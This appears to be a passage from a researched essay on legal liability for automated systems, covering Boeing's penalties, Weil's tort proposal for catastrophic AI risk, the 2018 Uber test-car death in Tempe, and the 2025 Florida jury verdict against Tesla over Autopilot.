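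The standard reply is that shareholders who lose money will choose more careful managers and tie their pay to safety, and sometimes they do. Boeing replaced Muilenburg and much of its top leadership, and the 2021 agreement gave it credit for that, but the blowout happened under the new leadership.

Boeing's record looks like that of a company that pays its penalties and carries on. When prosecutors made the 2021 deal, they listed a 1989 conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. The FAA collected a further $5.4 million in 2021 because Boeing had missed targets it accepted in 2015. Later that year, the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) set a civil penalty of $27.2 million and required Boeing to pay $17 million of it, about two and a half hours' revenue, within 30 days.

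Boeing is not unusual. Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official at the Department of Justice, said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 per cent of its significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had made one before. This is weaker evidence against fines than it sounds, because a firm with 150,000 employees has many chances to break the law and nobody can count the offences that the earlier penalty prevented. Fines look more effective in studies that can make a comparison. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that when a state fined one American pulp and paper mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from other mills, which now took the regulator seriously. Fines can work when they raise a firm's estimate of *p*, but a run of negotiated settlements with the same company may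 well lower its estimate of *D*, as happened with the Haifa parents.

Insurance could in principle remove the penalty altogether. Both of Boeing's criminal agreements forbid it to seek reimbursement of the penalty from anyone, or a tax deduction for it. The ban doesn't cover the families' compensation. Britain's financial regulator forbids firms to insure against its fines, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal refused to let the supermarket chain Safeway recover a competition fine from its own directors and employees. American states differ on whether insurers may cover punitive damages. California and New York forbid it, Georgia allows it, and companies in the stricter states can buy a policy in Bermuda. Directors are much better protected than one would expect from these rules. When Boeing's directors settled an earlier shareholder suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, their insurers paid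 the money to Boeing.

Insurance need not ruin deterrence, though. An insurer covering the robotaxi company, which pays $150 million after one accident in three, would expect to lose $5 million without the better sensors and $1 million with them. If the premium reflects that difference, the sensors still save the company $4 million. The incentive disappears only if the insurer cannot tell a careful company from a careless one and charges both the same, which is a real possibility when the technology is new and there is little accident data. Banning insurance makes more sense as a way to make the wrongdoer personally feel the punishment, but in a corporation it's not very clear who that would be.

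### Weil's proposal for risks too large to insure

Some possible harms are so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. A developer whose AI system might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion can lose, at most, everything it owns. This is an extreme case of the deterrence trap, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no courts to award damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the uninsurable risk early, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where a system did limited harm but could easily have done far worse.

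Suppose, in an invented example, that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million that the developer would never pay. The system is also likely to cause smaller, related accidents, with an expected cost of $20 million that the developer would pay. If a court added $5 of punitive damages to every $1 of compensation in the smaller cases, the developer would, on average, bear the full cost of both risks. Weil would not require malice or recklessness for these damages, because they are meant to make the developer take the risk into account, not to condemn the developer. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous systems and require them to carry insurance, so that there is money to cover the harm.

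The scheme extends Polinsky and Shavell's argument to its extreme case, where the injurer is certain to escape most of the liability. It would also conflict with current American law. Courts expect reprehensible conduct before they award punitive damages, and Weil accepts that dropping that requirement would be a large change. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. A ratio of five to one would fit under that limit, but if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the same calculation would give fifty to one, which would exceed it.

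The size of the award depends on an estimate of a disaster that has never happened, and opposing experts in a lawsuit could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Some dangerous systems might also give no warning before a catastrophe, leaving no earlier case in which a court could make the developer pay for that risk. Near misses also have to reach a court. A developer facing $6 in damages for every $1 of harm could offer its victim $3 to settle, and many victims would accept. The higher settlement would preserve part of the deterrent, but no judge would have examined how close the accident came to something worse.

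## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: the safety driver was convicted

In the Boeing case, the company admitted a crime and a jury acquitted the only employee who stood trial. After the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, prosecutors instead found no basis for charging Uber, which had built the driving system, and convicted the employee behind the wheel.

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was the safety driver, employed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Uber's software did all the driving, but Vasquez's duties were much like those of someone using driver assistance.

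### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timings below come from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
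|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
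| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. Radar detected her from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact. The software based its predictions on an object's type and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Both assumptions were wrong for Herzberg,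 who was walking steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing the road among the possible goals of pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

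If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Removing the pause alone would not have solved the problem, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking at the permitted rate of build-up and had only 1.2 seconds.

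Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, got a similar result on a closed track. A standard XC90 either missed a moving dummy with a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

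A camera in the car filmed Vasquez. The NTSB calculated that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the avenue where Herzberg later died. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

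### Decisions that left one person in charge

By the night of the crash, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had made several decisions that left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard. Besides suppressing the braking and disabling Volvo's systems, the NTSB described these:

- **One operator instead of two.** Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged what the software did. Uber then moved that task to a tablet for the driver, which let it run more cars. The second person had also been another pair of eyes, and a reminder to the driver of her duties.
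- **Cameras that supervisors rarely checked.** Supervisors usually looked at recordings of operators only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.
- **No safety manager.** The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations did the safety manager's job as well as his own.
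- **Software unprepared for jaywalkers.** Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed in the wrong place, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road.

Several of these decisions had a sensible reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking may be technically reasonable in a system that still produces false alarms. The pause is much less reasonable when the person who has to act during it is alone, gets no alert and works for a company that rarely checks whether she is watching.

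People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop supervising it properly. Researchers call this automation complacency, and have found it in air traffic control, in aviation and on the bridge of a passenger ship that ran aground. The less often a machine fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also applied the term to Uber's decision to drop the second employee when testing seemed to be going well.

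Uber corrected most of these weaknesses within nine months. It put two people in each car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Joan Pell's lawyer would call the revised software a reasonable alternative design, although Uber had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25, which made crashes easier to avoid.

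### Probable cause and legal fault

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing were also contributing factors.

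The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, even when it names a "probable cause." Congress has barred the use of any part of the agency's reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages, so Herzberg's family could not have put the findings about Uber before a jury. The bar does not mention criminal cases, and Vasquez's lawyers attached the report to a motion in her criminal case.

The ranking of causes is open to dispute. Marc Green, writing on Visual Expert, is surprised that the board accepted the evidence that people monitor automation badly and still named the operator as the cause. His objection has some force, because Uber kept a human in the car expecting the software to fail, and it had caught enough operators on their phones to expect the human to fail too. One could just as well call the missing safeguards the cause and the operator's distraction something they should have guarded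 against. Choosing the failure closest to the impact is a convention, and it tends to single out the person nearest the crash.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, misread the report in the opposite direction. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argued that her conduct "barely cracked" the board's top ten concerns, because it appears ninth in a list of findings. But the list follows the order of the analysis, not the importance of the findings. They also wrote that the board had traced her inattention directly to Uber's negligence, when it had concluded only that Uber's safety culture created conditions that contributed to her inattention.

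### The settlement, the letter and the plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, on undisclosed terms, and no civil court examined its conduct. Kratter and Morrison suspect that Uber paid quickly to keep its internal documents out of a lawsuit, but this is a guess by lawyers whose client stood to gain from it. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe, alleging that a brick path across the central reservation invited people to cross there, as Wamsley (2019) reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The city had put up signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, and after the crash it replaced the path with rocks.

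The criminal case began with the Maricopa County Attorney's office, which had previously worked with Uber and therefore passed the file to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a short letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Since the conflict of interest concerned only Uber, she sent the case back to Maricopa to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which probably did not accurately show what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. On the recording, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the spot at the same hour could see considerably better.

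Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter did not exonerate Uber. The letter came eight months before the NTSB's final report, and prosecutors did not charge the company after the report either.

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which required a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in her situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of with another person monitoring an automated one. The comparison matters because looking away for five seconds at 44 mph is plainly a gross lapse in a driver, whereas research suggests that monitors lapse often. But common behavior is not necessarily reasonable, and watching the road was most of her job at Uber.

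The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told NTSB investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said that the show, *The Voice*, was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If that is true, her employer's messages distracted her, which would make Uber look worse but would not do much to excuse her.

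Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, so no jury resolved these questions. The judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) adds that she had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The offence does not require a death, so her plea left open whether she was criminally responsible for Herzberg's death.

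Her lawyer had asked for six months' unsupervised probation, arguing that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was a matter of when, not if. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". (Prosecutors have since charged ordinary motorists over crashes on Tesla's Autopilot, but those drivers were not testing a product for an employer.)

Uber suffered other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash. The company then closed its Arizona operation, and Vasquez was among those who lost their jobs, about 300 people according to the Los Angeles Times.

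### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, the public and sometimes the law hold the nearest person responsible, despite that person's limited control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

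Her main examples come from older systems. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on. They had no direct gauge of the coolant level in a key tank, and another reading misled them. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the startled pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose so high that the stall warning stopped, and it sounded again whenever they began to correct the mistake. News coverage of both accidents focused on human error.

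Elish does not think this happens every time. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the operators largely escaped blame. They could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the software by the time the story reached the press. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

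Elish wrote before the indictment, and about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Vasquez's case fits the pattern in that she alone faced charges for a failure with many contributors. It fits less well on control, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the force of the impact. For the first 1.7 seconds after the radar detected Herzberg, the car was finishing a bend, and even a careful driver might not have looked in her direction. The car then entered a straight, streetlit stretch with a clear view, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet from the point of impact. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

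Vasquez had far more control than the Air France pilots had in practice, or than Pell's supervisor, who had less than a second to press stop. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she was not acting on a misleading instrument and only had to look up. Complacency is also a weaker defence for someone who starts a television show at about the time she sets off than for someone who stares at the road until her mind wanders. The NTSB called her behaviour both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency, which is probably right.

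So Vasquez does not seem to have taken the blame for something outside her control. A weaker version of Elish's idea is more convincing. The finding about an attentive operator concerns what Vasquez could have done that night, but Uber was running 40 such cars from Tempe with 254 operators. Over enough shifts, one of them was very likely to be looking away when the software failed, and only the company could do anything about that. Vasquez deserved blame, but it was unfair that nobody else had to answer in court. Some legislatures have since given the person in the driving seat immunity while an approved system is driving.

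### Why homicide by a company is hard to charge

Jurisdictions differ on whose crimes a company can be convicted for. In American federal law, as *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad Worse It's Too Narrow* (2021) explains, a company can be guilty of almost any crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job. Under that rule, Vasquez's offence might have been enough to convict Uber. Under Arizona's narrower code, a company is guilty of most felonies only if directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence, or if the company failed in a specific duty imposed by law.

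The first route needs a senior person who knew enough. In an organisation like Uber's, engineers know that the software drops an object's history, and others know why Volvo's brakes are off. Managers know that the second operator has gone, and supervisors know that some drivers watch their phones. Each fact alone looks like an ordinary engineering compromise or staffing problem, and the danger is obvious only to someone who knows them all. Uber had no safety manager, whose job would have been to put these facts together. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that appoints a safety manager and ignores the warnings is easier to prosecute than one that never asks about the risks.

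Lawyers disagree about whether Uber's managers nonetheless committed a crime. In McDermid and Porter, Phillip Morgan thinks it unlikely that any employee except the driver did. Stamp (2024) argues in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that Uber was culpable for negligent homicide and that Arizona's courts and legislators have consistently supported criminal sanctions for companies. The 18 phone violations show that Uber knew about the problem, but it dismissed half the offenders, which doesn't look like tolerance. An internal email described in Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* is more damaging. According to the email, executives had reportedly ignored detailed warnings from the company's safety team before the crash. If a senior manager read those warnings, the knowledge was less scattered than it seemed. Polk's letter does not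 mention the email.

The second route, breach of a specific legal duty, was barely available because Arizona had imposed so few duties. Under an order of 1 March 2018, a company had to send the state a written statement of compliance only if it tested cars with nobody inside. According to Law & Crime, the governor's aides told a newspaper that a company could be criminally liable "just like a person" if its driverless car negligently killed someone. But Uber's car had an operator in it, so Uber did not have to file a statement, and it didn't.

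This also ruled out a case like the one against Boeing, in which prosecutors charged the company with deception and not with causing the deaths. A lie is much easier to prove than a dangerous way of organising work, because it can be traced to a particular person and date. In Stanford CIS's *Uber death leaves questions about self-driving car liability unanswered*, Smith named giving false information to the government as one of the few things that would make a company's criminal liability more likely. Arizona had not asked to see any safety plans from Uber, so the company had little occasion to mislead the state about them.

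In some legal systems, a company can be convicted even if no single person in it had a guilty mind. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees of a bank knew, though that case concerned unreported cash transactions and courts have been wary of extending the idea. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 goes further. Under it, a company is guilty if a gross breach of a duty of care caused the death and the way senior management organised the company's activities was a substantial element in that breach. A British prosecutor could have built a case on the single operator, the unwatched cameras and the disabled brakes without finding one manager who knew about all three. The main penalty would still have been a fine, but the company would also have been convicted for the death itself.

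## Tesla Autopilot: a jury divides fault between driver and manufacturer

Uber settled quickly with Elaine Herzberg's family, so no jury compared the company's share of the blame with the safety driver's. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault for a fatal Tesla crash to the driver and 33 per cent to the company. The jury's awards left Tesla owing about $243 million, and the company has appealed.

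The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance package that steers the car within its lane and maintains its distance from the car in front. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must always watch the road.

### Card Sound Road, 25 April 2019

George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, he was on a call with American Airlines to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car drove straight across at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

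The two sides agreed on most of the facts, which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out in her ruling on which claims could go to trial, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on a road like this one, but McGee had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing it. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe, a pedestrian and the edge of the road, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The parties disagreed about whether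 pressing the accelerator had also switched off the automatic emergency braking.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later accepted that driving safely was his responsibility even with Autopilot on. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom thought a juror could believe both statements, just as a ship's captain can be responsible for the voyage and still trust the first mate to take over.

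Tesla had evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor of Autopilot. The system checked for hands on the wheel and chimed when it didn't detect them. A driver who ignored the chimes got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but only until he put the car into Park and back into Drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. On the final drive, he had already received one and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. People expect closer supervision from an employer such as Uber than from a carmaker with very many customers, but a longer automatic lockout would not have required anyone at Tesla to watch him.

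### What the jury could consider

Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims, and Bloom let two of them go to trial.

| Claim against Tesla | Result | Bloom's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Trial | Experts gave reliable evidence that Autopilot's design was a substantial cause of the crash |
| Failure to warn | Trial | The danger of relying on Autopilot was not plainly obvious, and the manual may have been too hard to reach |
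| Manufacturing defect | Dismissed | Nothing suggested that this car departed from Tesla's own design |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said |

On the manufacturing claim, the plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and that the court should wait because experts had not yet settled the question. Bloom called the argument specious because, as far as the evidence showed, McGee's software was the software Tesla meant him to have. If she had agreed with the plaintiffs, they would have had the one kind of product claim in which the manufacturer's care is really no defence.

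The design claim rested on three missing features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists them as a geofence, a camera to monitor the driver and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. A geofence uses the car's location to block a feature on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on along a country road with stop signs and pedestrians.

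Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone in a car without Autopilot, that other drivers run the same stop sign without it, and that a geofence would not have kept him from accelerating. But one of them, Mary Cummings, thought the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day. Bloom held that this evidence was enough for a jury. Florida law requires only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, and an accident can have several such factors. The plaintiffs' theory was essentially the NTSB's point about complacency in Tempe, except that here the complacent person was a customer who had bought the system from the company.

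The warning claim faced a similar difficulty because McGee had never read the manual, which in Florida normally defeats a claim about the manual's wording. Bloom still let the jury decide whether Tesla had made the electronic manual so hard to use that his failure to read it was partly Tesla's fault. She also held that the messages on the car's screen, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention the risk of death if they didn't, might not be adequate warnings.

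#### Marketing that the driver may never have seen

In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Parts of the video were staged, and one car crashed during filming. Two days before the Key Largo crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

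No evidence showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks, and he said Musk had not influenced his purchase. The evidence still mattered because a manufacturer does not have to warn of an obvious danger, and courts judge whether a danger is obvious by what an ordinary consumer would think, rather than by what one driver had seen. If the manufacturer keeps telling the public that its system drives better than people do, the danger of trusting it becomes less obvious. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. The same share of a large fleet would be many drivers.

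Regulators had made similar points. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not reply. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot had a great deal of control over the car but only weak checks on the driver, and that its name was misleading. Tesla argued that NHTSA, the agency with power to set the rules, had rejected the NTSB's recommendations.

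#### The crash data

A car like McGee's keeps a far better record of a crash than any witness, but the manufacturer is usually the one who can read it. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had kept Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports suggestions at trial that the company had also deleted data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher recovered data Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

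In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the court had prejudiced the jury by admitting evidence about the data, Musk's statements and other crashes. Tesla is right that such evidence can make jurors angry at a company without showing why a car crashed. But a plaintiff needs this data to prove a defect, and a manufacturer that withholds it weakens the claim before any jury hears it.

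### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury first put a value on the victims' losses, regardless of who was at fault. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was 33 per cent of each amount.

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million | $39.53 million |
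| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million | $46.90 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million | $86.43 million |

Florida is one of the states that generally hold each defendant to its own percentage, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.43 million from Tesla. He had already settled with them for an undisclosed sum. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's bill to $242.57 million. (Some headlines put the verdict at $329 million, because they included McGee's share.)

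Florida law caps punitive damages in most cases at three times the compensatory damages awarded to each claimant. Whether the jury exceeded the cap depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies:

- Measured against Tesla's $42.57 million, the punitive award is 4.7 times the compensation. The cap would be $127.71 million, and Tesla would save $72.29 million.
- Measured against the full $129 million, the award is about 1.6 times the compensation. The cap would be $387 million, so it would change nothing.

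The Chamber reports that Bloom used the full figure, and calls this a mistake. It argues that a defendant 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that also supports Tesla, adds that using the full figure punishes Tesla for McGee's share of the fault. Both rely on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 the company owed, not with the $300,000 the jury had found in total.

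*Coates* gives Tesla a strong argument, but the smoker in that case bore half the fault herself, whereas Benavides and Angulo did nothing wrong and suffered the whole $129 million in losses. The parties also disagree about a pretrial agreement to limit punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that the limit was three times its own share of the compensation, while the plaintiffs said the multiple applied to all of it.

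Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the total that gives Tesla the right incentive depends on what share of the harm caused by its system the company pays for. If the jury estimated the harm correctly, $242.57 million is right if that share is roughly half, and the lower cap's total of $170.28 million is right if it is about three-quarters. Nobody outside the company can work out the true share, partly because most of the payments are secret.

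### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and reports that she saw no new arguments in Tesla's motion. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of all three states filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to grant it judgment or a new trial, or at least to lower the punitive damages. The court had published no decision by early December 2026.

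Tesla says McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have saved his victims, and that Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance. It warns that if carmakers draw that lesson, they will abandon features that save lives. That would be a serious loss if Autopilot's steering is one of them. The Foundation cites figures that link driver-assistance systems to fewer crashes and insurance claims, but those systems include simple devices such as automatic emergency braking, which have a much better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, said in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A carmaker could therefore respond to the verdict by keeping emergency braking and putting stricter limits on the steering.

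It is also unsurprising that adding a feature creates new duties. Drivers have always dropped things, but a driver whose car steers itself has more reason to think he can spend several seconds looking for them.

#### Industry standards

Florida law assesses a design by the knowledge available when the product was made, which protects manufacturers from hindsight. Tesla's supporters say that Autopilot met every standard that applied in 2019, and that Florida courts rarely allow punitive damages against a company that can show this. They rely mainly on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in February 2025 refused to let the plaintiff in another Autopilot case seek punitive damages. The court described Autopilot as state-of-the-art and found no evidence that Tesla knew the system was likely to kill.

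Bloom gave two reasons for not following *Banner*. That court had ruled at an earlier stage, and it had not seen evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it, as other carmakers had. The Foundation replies that the *Banner* plaintiff asked for punitive damages only after the exchange of evidence was complete, which weakens the first reason. The second seems stronger, if the trial record supports it. Still, *Banner* is probably Tesla's best authority, because a federal court applying state law should normally follow the state's appeals courts.

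The appeal to standards is weaker on the facts, because a system can meet SAE's definition of Level 2 and still be bad at keeping its driver awake.

#### How bad the conduct was

Florida allows punitive damages in car cases only for reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The Foundation argues that Tesla studied driver attention, improved its warnings and updated its software, and that none of this looks like indifference. It also points out that the jury blamed McGee for two-thirds of the crash. The Chamber compares the $200 million punitive award with the civil penalties for breaking federal vehicle-safety law, which are capped at $105 million for a related series of violations.

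The plaintiffs say that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers misused Autopilot and could have restricted it, but chose to keep collecting data from their driving. Before the trial, Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit. She relied on Tesla's refusal to fit a geofence after the NTSB's warning.

McGee's 67 per cent doesn't help Tesla much on this point. The percentages divide responsibility for one crash, in which he plainly made the worst mistake in the final seconds. Tesla's decision about where Autopilot would work affected everyone who drove one of its cars or stood near one, so a jury could consistently find that Tesla contributed less than McGee to this crash and still behaved recklessly. Whether the evidence was clear and convincing, as Florida requires for punitive damages, is a closer question,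 because improving a warning counts somewhat in Tesla's favour even if a better remedy was available.

### When the driver answers alone

Tesla had won earlier Autopilot trials. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected the claim of Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a kerb on a city street. That October, jurors in Riverside, California, cleared the company over the death of Micah Lee, who had been drinking and whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. The vote was nine to three, on the fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette Law School writes that the jury had no trouble absolving Tesla.

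The Riverside jurors had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, a claim that Bloom dismissed in the Florida case. The Florida jury considered whether Tesla should have designed the whole system differently, and the claim for punitive damages gave the plaintiffs a reason to show what the company had known and said. Benavides and Angulo were also easier to sympathise with than a driver who ignores a warning, because they had received no warning and had never agreed to supervise the system.

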